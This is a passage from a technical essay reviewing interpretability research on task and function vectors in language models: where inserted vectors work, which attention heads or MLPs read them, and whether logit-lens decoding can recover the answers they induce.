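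The failure of the extracted vectors is harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues took each vector from the same position at which they inserted it. A vector inserted at the fourth token came from the fourth token of the few-shot prompt. If that prompt begins "I hate this movie. Sentiment: negative", the fourth token is "movie", and its state can depend only on the words up to that point. No label has appeared yet, so this state can't represent the task. In the word tasks, where a demonstration is only a few tokens long, at most one answer has appeared by the fourth token.

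One could test the insertion position alone by taking the vector from the last token of the few-shot prompt, as usual, and adding it at each position of the zero-shot prompt in turn. If the vector failed at the fourth token, the new position would have to be the cause.

The source position could also matter in subtler ways. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) trained small transformers from scratch and found that they stored the task at the demonstrations' output positions. The paper suggests that pretrained language models store the task at the arrow because the arrow already has a meaning from pretraining.

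The learned vector's 78.4% also needs careful interpretation, because the fourth token isn't in the same place in every task. Prompts for RTE and SNLI start with "The question is:", so the fourth token comes before the query. The vector can't combine with the query at that position, so later heads have to combine them. But a prompt for capital cities can be as short as "Peru Answer:", so its fourth token, if it has one, is at or near the end. Yang and colleagues skipped prompts with fewer than four tokens.

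The four classification tasks can't account for the whole 78.4% average, because even if the model got all of them right, it would have to average about 50% on the three word tasks. However, some of that success may come from prompts in which the vector hardly moved. Separate scores for RTE and SNLI would best show whether a vector works when inserted well before the end of the prompt, but Yang and colleagues report only the average.

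The pattern holds in most of Yang and colleagues' other models. In seven of the eight they tested, moving the learned vector to the fourth token lowered accuracy by at most 9 percentage points. In the eighth, Qwen2.5 32B, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 36.0%. They don't investigate the exception, but perhaps fewer attention heads in the upper half of that model attend that far back.

### Several positions or several layers at once

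Yang and colleagues inserted a separate vector at each of the last five tokens. With learned vectors, this raised accuracy in six of the eight models. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest gain was in Qwen2.5 32B, from 75.6% to 87.2%.

Extracted task vectors did worse with five positions than with one, but using five can erase the query. A task vector replaces the old state, and five tokens can cover all of "Peru Answer:". The later layers then have no information about "Peru", so the model can only answer the query from the prompt the vectors were extracted from. Function vectors are added to the old state, which leaves the query in place, and in Llama 3.1 8B they lost much less. But the erased query can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama 3.2 3B function vectors lost 15 percentage points and task vectors lost about 6.

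The test with many layers has a similar problem. If we replace the last token's state at every fourth layer of a 32-layer model, the final replacement comes at layer 28. A state from that depth usually contains the answer to the dummy query, so the good replacements at earlier layers no longer matter. With function vectors, the test adds eight copies of the vector to the residual stream, and their sum may be too large.

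Learned vectors at several layers avoid both problems, but accuracy rose in four models and fell slightly in the other four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's main comparison gives 82.4%, just below the result for one layer, while a separate table gives 86.4% for what appears to be the same setting. That table also gives 88.5% for a vector at every eighth layer and 82.4% for one at every second layer, so more vectors don't necessarily help.

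Overfitting is a plausible reason for the drop to 51.4% when Yang and colleagues inserted vectors at five positions in every fourth layer. They had to train forty vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about 164,000 in total, on at most 120 countries from the capital-city dataset.

Ding and colleagues studied a different arrangement, in which many positions share one vector. They add vectors to the input embeddings, before the first layer, and limit the total length of the change. If *n* tokens share a vector *w*, each gets *w*/√*n*. Now suppose that only *k* of those tokens have any influence on the answer. For small changes, the benefit compared with using only those *k* tokens is

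√(k/n)

With 2 useful tokens out of 100, it is √0.02, or about 14%. The rest of the change is made at tokens where it has no effect.

Ding and colleagues measured how sensitive the error is to each token in Idefics2, a model that processes images and text, on a flower-classification task. The final token and the words that introduce the answer accounted for 76% of the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change at each token would affect the error. So the end of the prompt can be the most sensitive place even before the first layer. One vector spread over all tokens would have given these tokens less than 2% of the change, because the image takes up so many tokens. Ding and colleagues therefore train one vector for the end of the prompt and another for the remaining tokens.

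### Adding vectors to a few-shot prompt

A few-shot prompt has an arrow in every demonstration, and each is a possible insertion site. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared two interventions, replacing the state at only the last arrow and replacing it at every arrow. They used LLaMA 13B and took each vector from a prompt with ten demonstrations.

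| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the vector at the last arrow. The other vectors added 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points on average, only about two to three times the variation between repeated trials. They helped most consistently on tasks that mix a mapping with its reverse, such as "a → A, B → b", where a single task vector does poorly. With four demonstrations, accuracy on these tasks rose from 70.4% to 72.5%. On grammar tasks such as plurals and past tenses, the other vectors made almost no difference.

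Dong and colleagues propose that each arrow acts as a further demonstration, so inserting a vector at every arrow gives the model more to learn from. But they also made each vector from a different ten-demonstration prompt. A final prompt with four demonstrations has five arrows, so its five vectors draw on up to 50 examples, while a single vector draws on ten. Averaging the five vectors and inserting the result only at the last arrow would show whether the benefit comes from the extra positions or the extra examples.

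Yang and colleagues got much worse results from extracted vectors in few-shot prompts. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly under 80% without a vector, 56.1% with a task vector and 74.8% with a function vector. A learned vector trained on such prompts raised accuracy to 84.6%. The two groups' results probably differ partly because Dong and colleagues took vectors from prompts with ten demonstrations and inserted them into prompts with fewer, so the vector could supply something the prompt lacked. Yang and colleagues used eight demonstrations in both prompts. The models, tasks and insertion layers also differed.

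### Answers of more than one word

In their main tests, Todd and colleagues count an answer as correct if its first token is right, so they only need to insert the vector once. Longer answers bring back the problem of earlier positions, because the model predicts each new token at the position of the one before it. A function vector added at layer 9 to the prompt's last token can influence the second answer token only through heads that attend back to that position.

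Todd and colleagues avoid depending on those heads by adding the vector again at every new token. They tested this in GPT-J on ordinary sentences instead of the question-and-answer format from which they had extracted the vectors. The table shows how often the model produced the right antonym of *x* within five new tokens.

| Prompt | Without the vector | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
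| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |
| A longer sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 2.7% | 46.0% |

These results are about as good as the 48.2% for antonyms in zero-shot prompts, although the five-token limit gives the model more chances to produce the right word. The fourth prompt is a request for a synonym, yet the model still gives the antonym about half the time.

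The model can write a few words before it gives the answer. Given "When I think of sit, I usually", it wrote "think of" before the antonym "stand", so the vector was added at three positions before the answer appeared. Results for other tasks varied more. With the capital-city vector, GPT-J named the right city within ten tokens in 57 to 72% of cases, depending on the sentence, compared with 4 to 23% without it. With the English-to-French vector, it gave the right translation within five tokens in 19 to 51% of cases.

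The exact token where the vector is inserted seems to matter less than its position at the end of the prompt. Todd and colleagues also tried 20 other layouts for question-and-answer prompts, with different labels and separators. Inserting the vector in these layouts raised average zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0%, compared with 57.5% in the original layout. Accuracy varied a lot between layouts.

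Adding the vector at every step can also make the model continue the task after it has finished. In one example, GPT-J translated "knight" as "chevalier" and then started a new sentence in French. Todd and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the vector captured more than single-word translation. But they were still adding the vector while the model wrote that sentence, and a model that has just written a French word may continue in French even without the vector. If the model no longer continued in French when they stopped adding the vector after the first translated word, the repeated insertion would be the more likely cause.

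Repeated insertion is also common in related work on steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies its vectors at every step of generation. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) does the same to change the tense and aspect of verbs, and also checks whether the output has become repetitive or lost its verb. Todd and colleagues search only for the target word, so their scores would not reflect these problems.

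Trained vectors don't always have to be inserted again at each new token. Ding and colleagues add their two vectors once, to the prompt, and don't alter the generated tokens. All layers then compute their keys and values from the altered prompt, and each new token can attend to them. On a measure of how closely image captions match those written by people, LLaVA-Interleave-7B scored 107.3 without demonstrations, 124.6 with 32 demonstrations and 130.5 with the two vectors. But the model already wrote fairly good captions without help, so the vectors may mostly have had to set the style. Todd and colleagues don't report whether a function vector added once at layer 9 could carry GPT-J through "think of stand".

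## Which parts of the model read the inserted vector?

In large language models, attention heads above the insertion layer seem to do much of the reading, but MLPs may also read the vector. When Yang and colleagues disabled a tenth of those heads, chosen for their influence on the answer, accuracy fell by more than a third. Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained a small transformer in which an MLP reads the task vector (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, 2026). These results are compatible because a head can pass the vector to an MLP, which can then combine it with the query.

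### What a later head does with the vector

A head writes a weighted sum of the states h(j) that it attends to, each passed through its OV circuit. Adding a vector θ at the last position N, just before the head's layer, changes the state there to h(N) + θ. If the attention weights stay the same, the head now writes an extra

A(N,N) · W_O W_V · θ

Yang and colleagues derive this term with the attention weights held fixed. Its size depends on the last token's attention weight on itself. If two heads have equally strong OV circuits, one where this weight is 40% passes on twenty times as much of θ as one where it is 2%.

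The vector can also change where the head attends. If A′ stands for the new attention weights, the full change in the head's output is

Δa = A′(N,N) · W_O W_V · θ + Σⱼ [A′(N,j) − A(N,j)] · W_O W_V · h(j)

The term with θ is what the head copies from the vector. The sum is the effect of looking elsewhere. (Both formulas ignore normalisation.)

A head can respond strongly to the inserted vector without copying any of it, because the vector can change where the head attends. In the toy residual stream, let θ be the task-only vector (0, 5), and suppose that a head's OV circuit passes on only the first number (the query), which is 6 over "awake" and 3 over the arrow. The head copies nothing from θ, whose first number is 0. Without θ, the head gives 20% of its attention to "awake" and 80% to the arrow, so it writes 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. If θ shifts these shares to 90% and 10%, the head writes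 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7, which brings more information about the query to the arrow.

Copying alone isn't enough for some tasks. An antonym vector's effect on the word scores has to depend on the query, but W_O W_V · θ is the same for every query, and the attention weight can only scale it. Several copying heads could produce this dependence only if the query determined which of them attended to the arrow. Otherwise, a head has to fetch different information for each query, or an MLP has to combine the vector with the query.

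### Rebuilding the vector from OV circuits

Yang and colleagues tested how much of a learned vector's effect the OV circuits can explain. They inserted vectors at the middle layer of each model and built a substitute for θ as follows:

1. Multiply θ by the OV circuit of every head above the insertion point.
2. Add up the results.
3. Rescale the sum to the length of θ.
4. Insert it where θ used to go, and add the original θ to the state at the last layer.

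Step 4 restores the direct effect of θ on the word scores. Leaving out the addition at the last layer made almost no difference, so this direct effect doesn't explain the rebuilt vector's accuracy.

According to an online summary of Yang and colleagues' paper, accuracy was 83% with the learned vector, 52% with the rebuilt one and 0% with neither. The 83% matches a table in the paper for Llama 3.1 8B. The other two numbers are harder to check because the paper shows them only in charts. If they are right, the rebuilt vector recovers a little under two thirds of the learned vector's effect. The method also worked in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, but failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B.

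Even where the method works, it gives only indirect evidence that heads read the vector. In an ordinary run, each head writes its contribution in its own layer, in proportion to its attention to the last token. The rebuilt vector weights every head equally and adds all the contributions at the middle layer, so later heads and MLPs process them again. Its success shows that the sum points in a useful direction, but turning it into an answer could still require MLPs.

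Yang and colleagues also tried adding each layer's contribution at that layer, which is closer to an ordinary run, but accuracy was lower. They suspect this is because states differ so much in size between layers that it is hard to choose the right length for each contribution.

The 52% could also come almost entirely from the four classification tasks, where copying θ may be enough to favour the labels. The average therefore doesn't show whether the rebuilt vector works for antonyms or capital cities.

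### The same test for MLPs

To test the MLPs, Yang and colleagues passed θ through each MLP above the insertion point and added up the outputs. This sum recovered far less of the effect than the vector built from OV circuits, and combining the two was no better than using the OV circuits alone. They conclude that MLPs don't explain the missing accuracy, and attribute it to the model's non-linear operations and to side effects of inserting the rebuilt vector, such as changes in attention.

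The test does not support a conclusion this strong, because the MLPs received the vector without the query. The MLP unit in the earlier example computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* stands for the query "awake" and *b* for the task "opposites".

| What the unit receives | *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The vector alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The query and the vector | 1 | 1 | 1 |

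In an ordinary run, adding the vector raises this unit's output from 0 to 1. But the test measures the unit's output for the vector alone, which is 0. It therefore misses the units that apply the task to the query, which are the ones we most want to find. A better measure would be

MLP(h + θ) − MLP(h)

for the state h of each query. This captures the unit's response when both pieces of information are present.

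### Removing the key heads

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues removed heads instead of imitating them. With the vector in place, they scored every head above the insertion layer by

|a| · |∂P(y)/∂a|

where a is the head's output at the last token and P(y) is the probability of the right answer. The derivative measures how strongly a small change in the output affects that probability, so the score is a rough estimate of the effect of removing the head. If the output has size 2 and each unit of change alters the probability by 0.03, the score is 0.06. The absolute values remove the sign, so a head that works against the right answer can score as highly as one that supports it.

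They call the top 10% the key heads and set their outputs to zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer, so about 500 heads are above the middle layer, and about 50 of those are key heads. According to the online summary, zeroing the key heads lowered accuracy from 83% to 51%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 78%.

Removing key heads did far more damage than removing random ones in all eight models, including the three in which the OV method failed. So the evidence that these heads matter is stronger than the evidence that they work by copying the vector. In those three models, the key heads might respond mainly by changing where they attend, which the OV method does not account for.

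However, a key head doesn't necessarily read the vector, because the score is based on the head's whole output. Suppose a head copies "awake" to the arrow whether or not the vector is there. The model may need this information to produce "asleep", so the head could get a high score, and removing it would lower accuracy, even though it ignores θ.

A cleaner test would replace each key head's output with its output from a run without the vector, instead of setting it to zero. This would remove the head's response to θ but keep its normal output. If accuracy still fell to around 51%, the key heads' responses to θ would be the likely cause.

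The random heads are also a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues found that they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, a pattern called an attention sink, and heads that do this often contribute very little. Across the whole SST-2 test set, the key heads put a larger share of their attention on the last eighth of each prompt than the random heads did.

Under the formula, heads that copy θ should attend to the end of the prompt, since the copied term is proportional to A(N,N). But the score also depends on the size of a head's output, so it tends to exclude heads with very small outputs. A fairer comparison would use random heads with outputs as large as those of the key heads.

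### Do the readers stay at fixed depths?

In all eight models, the key heads were most concentrated just above the insertion layer. Five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, had a second concentration in the final layers. Yang and colleagues interpret the lower group as where the vector starts to influence the model, and the upper group as heads that integrate its effects into the output.

They inserted the vector only at the middle of the model, so a head just above the insertion layer was also just above the middle. Two explanations therefore fit equally well. The model may have heads at a fixed depth that read task information, or the first heads after the insertion layer may do most of the reading, wherever that layer is. Moving the insertion layer would distinguish between them. For a 32-layer model, the predictions would be roughly as follows.

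| Insertion layer | Fixed readers in layers 16–20 | Readers that follow the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Key heads in layers 16–20 | Key heads in layers 8–12 |
| 16 | Key heads in layers 16–20 | Key heads in layers 16–20 |
| 24 | No readers left, so the vector fails | Key heads in layers 24–28 |

The published experiment covers only the middle row, where the predictions are the same.

If the components that read the vector sit at fixed layers, that would explain why function vectors fail when inserted at late layers. Results from learned vectors can't show whether those layers are fixed, because training fits each vector to the layers above its insertion point. The attention heads that matter most for a learned vector would probably change with the insertion layer, even if the model usually read tasks at a fixed depth.

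The experiment should therefore use the same function vector at every layer, rescaled to suit the size of the states there. It should also measure the heads' scores without any vector. Heads just above the insertion layer might score highly for reasons unrelated to θ, because an early head can influence the answer through all the layers above it. If the same heads scored highly without the vector, their position would be weak evidence of where the model reads it.

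Yang and colleagues think OV circuits are mainly responsible for rotating an inserted vector towards the labels, so they expect attention heads to process the vector soon after an early insertion. But they tested the OV circuits only with vectors inserted at the middle layer.

### A small model in which an MLP reads the task

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences made from ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of K hidden rules. A rule gives the probability of each next symbol, depending on the current one. For example, symbol 3 might usually lead to 7 under rule A and to 1 under rule B. Each rule stands in for a task that the model has to identify.

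If K isn't too large (they estimate a limit of about 7,000) and training lasts long enough, the model memorises the rules. It then makes each prediction in four steps:

1. The first attention layer brings the previous symbol to each position.
2. The first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols.
3. The second attention layer averages these encodings over the sequence. The average, φ, is the task vector.
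4. The second MLP combines φ with the current symbol to predict the next one.

In symbols, with λ for the encoding of a pair and ψ for the combination in the last step,

φ = (1/n) · Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

Gibson and colleagues traced these steps by replacing the signal between two components with its average, one connection at a time, and measuring how much the prediction changed.

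They then tested whether the second MLP gets the rule from φ. They ran the model on sequences from rule A and saved the output of the second attention layer. Then they ran it on sequences from rule B, but overwrote that layer's output with the saved one. If the current symbol in a rule B sequence is 3, the model should predict 7 if it takes the rule from φ and 1 if it still follows rule B.

The model took the rule from φ. In a version trained on 128 rules, its predictions resembled those of an ideal predictor that infers the rule from the first sequence and takes the current symbol from the second. The same happened when the two sequences were swapped. The reported measure is similarity to the ideal predictor's probabilities, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the results from large models.

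Only the second MLP and a linear readout come after φ. The MLP must combine φ with the current symbol, because with the readout alone, φ would add the same amounts to the scores whatever that symbol was.

A separate training experiment also suggests that the second MLP can use information about the rule. Models trained on more than about 94 rules normally first learn to predict the way an induction head does, which doesn't require a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues gave the second MLP the true identity of the rule during training, the models memorised faster and this threshold rose about tenfold.

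Earlier in training, some of the models identify the rule in a simpler way, from how often each symbol appears. The first attention layer then forms the task vector, and the MLPs after it decode the rule. Overwriting that layer's output also changed which rule the model followed. So the depth at which these models start reading the vector can vary, though not by much, since they have only two layers.

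The model's design also limits what we can infer about larger models. No attention layer follows φ, so no head could have read it, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B, half the heads are above a vector inserted at the middle layer. Gibson and colleagues also replaced the output of the component that normally writes the task vector, so the MLP received the new vector where it had received one during training. A function vector inserted into a large model may instead arrive at an unusual depth.

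### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) studied what a task vector contains in a pretrained model, Gemma 1 2B. It used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning.

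They made each task vector by averaging the states at the arrows of many few-shot prompts, and worked mainly at layer 12, where the vectors were most effective. Passing a vector through the autoencoder gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector worked less well. So they adjusted the features' weights *w* to minimise

L(w) + λ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where L(w) is the model's error on zero-shot prompts with the rebuilt vector added. The second term penalises the use of many features, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Across several Gemma models, this removed 50 to 80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect.

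The remaining features included some that Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, these become active just before the model would complete a task. For example, an antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In few-shot prompts, 89.8% of these features' activity was at the arrows and 6.5% at the outputs of demonstrations. Adding one execution feature to a zero-shot prompt usually helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. However, related tasks, such as different kinds of translation, shared some features.

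Task-detection features are active earlier in the prompt, where the text shows that a task has just been done. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that disabling them also disabled the execution features. The detection features affected the execution features through both attention heads and MLPs.

A vector inserted into a zero-shot prompt already contains the execution features, so the model doesn't have to detect the task. The components that link detection to execution therefore help to write the task vector, and different components may read it. Execution features are only directions in the residual stream, so a later head or MLP has to read them and change the answer.

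A feature can also track a task without being necessary for it. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) studied models that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Typically three to five features closely tracked details such as the number of marked tokens, but setting them to zero barely lowered accuracy. The evidence that execution features affect the answer is better, since adding them improves performance. That tests whether they can trigger the task, but testing whether the model needs them requires removing them.

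### Separating the roles of heads and MLPs

Other work also points to MLPs. Yang and colleagues cite Merullo and co-authors for extracting task vectors from MLP outputs, which suggests that these outputs can carry task information but doesn't show whether the MLPs were applying the task or helping to form the vector. Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence with the capital-letters instruction, where disabling important MLP neurons above the insertion layer quickly destroyed performance.

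Heads and MLPs could both be necessary. To answer "awake →", one head might fetch "awake" while another turns θ into a form that a later MLP can use, and the MLP might then combine the two into "asleep". Removing any of these components would lower accuracy. So a drop in accuracy after removing key heads or disabling MLP neurons doesn't show that the other kind of component is unimportant.

A more informative experiment would subtract the inserted vector θ from the input to one kind of component at a time and leave it in place for all the others. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. Each component of that kind can then respond to what other components have written to the stream, but not directly to θ.

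| Components that can't see θ | If only heads read it directly | If only MLPs read it directly |
|---|---|---|
| All heads above the insertion | The vector fails | The vector still works |
| All MLPs above the insertion | The vector still works | The vector fails |

If accuracy fell in both cases, heads and MLPs would both be reading the vector directly. Each task would need its own score, since heads might be enough for film reviews but not for antonyms. Inserting the same function vector at several depths, and hiding θ from one layer at a time for each, would also show whether the layers that read it stay the same or change with the insertion depth.

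## Does the vector carry the answer or an instruction to compute it?

A function vector seems to carry something close to an instruction, because the layers above it must combine it with the query to find the answer. For some tasks, it may mostly raise the probability of the possible answers as a group. The best evidence comes from rebuilding function vectors out of the words they decode to. The measurements in *Steerable but Not Decodable* don't support its stronger claim that some vectors make a model give answers that the logit lens can't decode at any layer.

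Whether a vector carries the answer or an instruction affects how late it can be added. A vector that points directly at "asleep" in the output matrix would work even after the last layer, because it only has to raise one score. A vector that represents "give the opposite" would be useless there, since no layers remain to find the opposite of "awake". A vector that favours all capital cities is an intermediate case. If we add it late, the model will name a capital, but for "Peru" it will name Lima only if the state already scores Lima above the other capitals.

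A function vector is an average over many queries, so it can't contain the answer to a particular new query. It is still an open question whether the vector does more than favour the right kind of word.

### Rebuilding a function vector from its words

Todd and colleagues decoded GPT-J's function vectors with the logit lens. For several tasks, the top words were the kind the task calls for. To test whether those words made a vector work, they searched for a new vector that decoded to the same probabilities for only the 100 most likely words. They also built a version that matched all 50,000 or so words. The table shows zero-shot accuracy with each vector.

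| Task | Some of the top words | Original vector | Rebuilt from 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | Mostly fragments | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
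| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The 100-word vectors matched the target probabilities almost perfectly, yet the one for antonyms did no better than the 5.5% that GPT-J averages over these tasks with no vector. A state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so matching the top 100 words leaves most directions free, which helps to explain the result. Whatever makes GPT-J produce antonyms seems to be in the part of the vector that those words don't determine.

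Matching the scores of all the words constrains the rebuilt vector much more tightly. There are about 50,000 scores and only 4,096 numbers in the vector, so it should point in nearly the same direction as the original. Its 39.6% on antonyms is therefore no evidence that the task is stored as a list of words. Decoding also normalises the vector first, so the scores don't depend on its length, and a rebuilt vector of the wrong length could do badly even if its direction were right.

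Capital cities are the exception. 100 words were enough for 58.1%, although this result varied a lot between runs. On this task, the vector may work largely by making capitals more likely, while GPT-J selects the one that matches the country.

A set of favoured words is a less convincing explanation for another of Todd and colleagues' experiments. Given a list such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to name the capital of the first country, and another is to name the capital of the last. The two tasks have the same possible answers. Todd and colleagues made a vector for the second task by arithmetic:

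last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The two "copy" vectors come from tasks that repeat the last or first item. With the combined vector, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten demonstrations and 15% with a function vector extracted from the task itself. If a vector only favoured the capitals of the five listed countries, and GPT-J chose among them at random, it would be right 20% of the time. But GPT-J may prefer the last country anyway, and the same arithmetic gave only 7% accuracy when the task was to give the opposite of the last word.

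### Learned vectors at different depths

Vectors for the same task can decode to very different words. On film reviews in Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vector for layer 24 decoded to words related to the task, while the one for layer 8 decoded to unrelated words. Later layers had to rotate the layer 8 vector towards the labels.

That rotation also means that a vector that decodes to nonsense doesn't necessarily carry an instruction. It might favour a set of answers in a form that the output matrix can't decode yet. Yang and colleagues found something similar in the states themselves when they fitted a full matrix that maps the steered states at one layer to the final states, then applied it to separate prompts. Decoding the mapped states was substantially more accurate than applying the logit lens directly. So the lens can miss an answer that a single matrix multiplication would reveal, at least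 when there are only two labels.

### Steering and reading in six models

*Steerable but Not Decodable* compares what a vector can make a model do with what the logit lens can read. It covers 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. This single-author paper appeared as a preprint, and the ICML 2026 website lists it with a revised abstract.

Each vector is the average last-token state on prompts with five demonstrations, minus the average on the same queries without demonstrations. It is closer to an averaged task vector than to Todd and colleagues' sum of attention-head outputs, so the results may not apply to function vectors as originally defined.

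A task counts as steerable in a model if accuracy with the vector exceeds 10%. It counts as readable if, at the best layer, the answer's first token is among the lens's top ten for more than 10% of queries. The most prominent example of a task that is steerable but not readable is naming capital cities in base Llama 3.1 8B. With a vector at layer 4, the model was right 88% of the time, but the capital's first token was in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of queries at any layer.

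The 88% comes from the best of eight prompt templates, and the average is 66.5%. The author also chose the layer and strength after seeing the results on only 50 test prompts per template. This inflates the scores, but it can't plausibly explain a rise from 8% without the vector to 66.5% with it.

The choice between best-template and average accuracy matters more for the overall counts. The paper defines steering success by average accuracy over templates, but its published counts match those computed from the best template's accuracy. Applying the stated rule to the paper's tables gives different totals for the 72 combinations of task and model.

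| Result | Published count | Count by the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable and readable | 58 | 53 |
| Readable only | 3 | 8 |
| Steerable only | 10 | 9 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 |

By either count, the answer was readable through the lens in most cases where steering worked. "Readable only" cases look rare in the published count, but under the stated rule there are eight, nearly as many as the nine "steerable only" cases. Three of the eight come from a sentiment task that has only two polarities to choose between, so passing 10% means little there, and excluding them leaves five.

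### The missing answer at the last layer

The 5.6% for capitals comes from prompts without the vector. The lens was most successful at layer 32, the last layer, where it gives the model's own output. So the figure shows that, without steering, base Llama rarely had the right token among its ten most likely next tokens. It doesn't show that the answer was hidden during a steered run.

The author also applied the lens after steering. For capitals in base Llama, top-ten accuracy stayed at or below 7.8% at every later layer and for every template. If those layers include the last one, as they do in the unsteered readings, this is hard to reconcile with 88% accuracy, because a model that begins its reply with the capital must rank the capital's first token highest in its output.

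One possible explanation is that the two scores are based on different tokens. Steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens checks only the next token. If the steered model continues "The capital of Peru is" with "the city of Lima", the steering counts as successful, but the lens finds "the". To read "Lima", one would have to apply the lens at the word "of".

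Spacing could cause the same problem. "Lima" with a space before it and "Lima" without one can be different tokens. The author encoded each answer both ways and used whichever gave a valid first token, but that rule doesn't determine which to use when both are valid. For the task of naming a word's first letter, the author always checked the lens output for the letter without a space, but after "The first letter of apple is", a model would normally produce the letter with a space before it.

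The first-letter task accounts for three of the ten published "steerable only" cases and for the largest gap, 96% against 4.7% in instruction-tuned Llama. Its steering score is doubtful, because a single letter can easily appear by chance in three generated tokens. Instruction-tuned Gemma 2 scored 41% on this task without demonstrations and only 15% with five, which suggests that the score doesn't measure the task well.

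These problems undermine the claim that steering leaves no readable answer at any layer. A fairer test would apply the lens to steered prompts at the position that predicts the answer, and accept the token with or without a space. The lens result at the last layer would then have to match the steering score, and the first layer at which the answer appeared would be informative.

### Stronger decoders

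The author also tried two trained decoders. The first was a simplified tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each dimension of a state separately. This check started from 14 "steerable only" cases instead of ten, and 13 remained unreadable. But unlike Belrose and colleagues' full matrix, the simplified lens can't rotate a state, so its failure is weaker evidence than the full version's would be.

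A bigger problem is that the tuned lens is trained to turn a middle state into the final state of the same unsteered prompt. Even a perfect version would only reproduce the model's unsteered output, which contained the capital for 5.6% of queries. The tuned lens also scored 5.6%.

The second decoder was a small neural network, or probe, trained to predict the answer from an unsteered state and tested on queries it hadn't seen. An identical probe trained on shuffled answers served as a control. The probe could decode the answer in five of the ten "steerable only" cases. For capitals in base Llama, it scored 39.6% at layer 2, compared with 12.5% for the control. For first letters in instruction-tuned Gemma 2, it scored 91.2%, compared with 34.6%.

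However, a probe can find an answer that the model hasn't computed. If a state encodes the word "apple", the probe may learn to derive the letter *a* from it. Its success shows only that the state contains enough information to work out the answer, not that the state already contains it.

The probe's failures are also hard to interpret. Three of the five cases that stayed unreadable come from the task of naming an object's colour, which has only about eight labels. A probe that lists every colour will always have the right one in its top ten. Across the six models, the real probes scored 82 to 88% on this task and the controls 88 to 99%, so the test couldn't have detected knowledge of an object's colour.

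On some other tasks, the probe was much worse than the plain logit lens. For plurals in base Llama, the probe scored 5.6% and the lens 70%. Almost every noun has its own plural, so the probe had to produce words that were never answers in its training data. The probe therefore isn't a better decoder in general, and another method may still decode an answer that it misses.

### The contrast between Mistral and the other models

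In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's accuracy on object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, steering hardly changed the lens's readings for the "steerable only" tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* suggests that vectors write answers into Mistral's states, but change how attention heads or MLPs behave in Llama and Gemma.

The contrast isn't consistent within the families. For capitals in instruction-tuned Mistral, readability rose by only 7.8 percentage points. In both Llama models, readability tended to rise most for the tasks that responded best to steering (correlations of 0.84 and 0.82). The families also use different tokenisers, so a mismatch over spaces could affect some families more than others.

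A readable answer wouldn't show that the vector carried it either, because the answer would also become readable if Mistral's later layers computed it by following an instruction. To tell which account is right, we would need to know how soon after the insertion the answer becomes readable.

### What the instruction might contain

The templates in these experiments name the task, as in "The capital of Peru is" or "antonym(awake) =". Base Llama answered 8% of the capital-city prompts correctly without demonstrations and 84% with five. The question was already clear, so the demonstrations may mainly have led the model to reply immediately with a single name, and the vector may do the same. Todd and colleagues' tests are better evidence that a vector can specify the task, because their prompts often didn't name it, and in one test the vector made the model produce antonyms even though the prompt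 called for a synonym.

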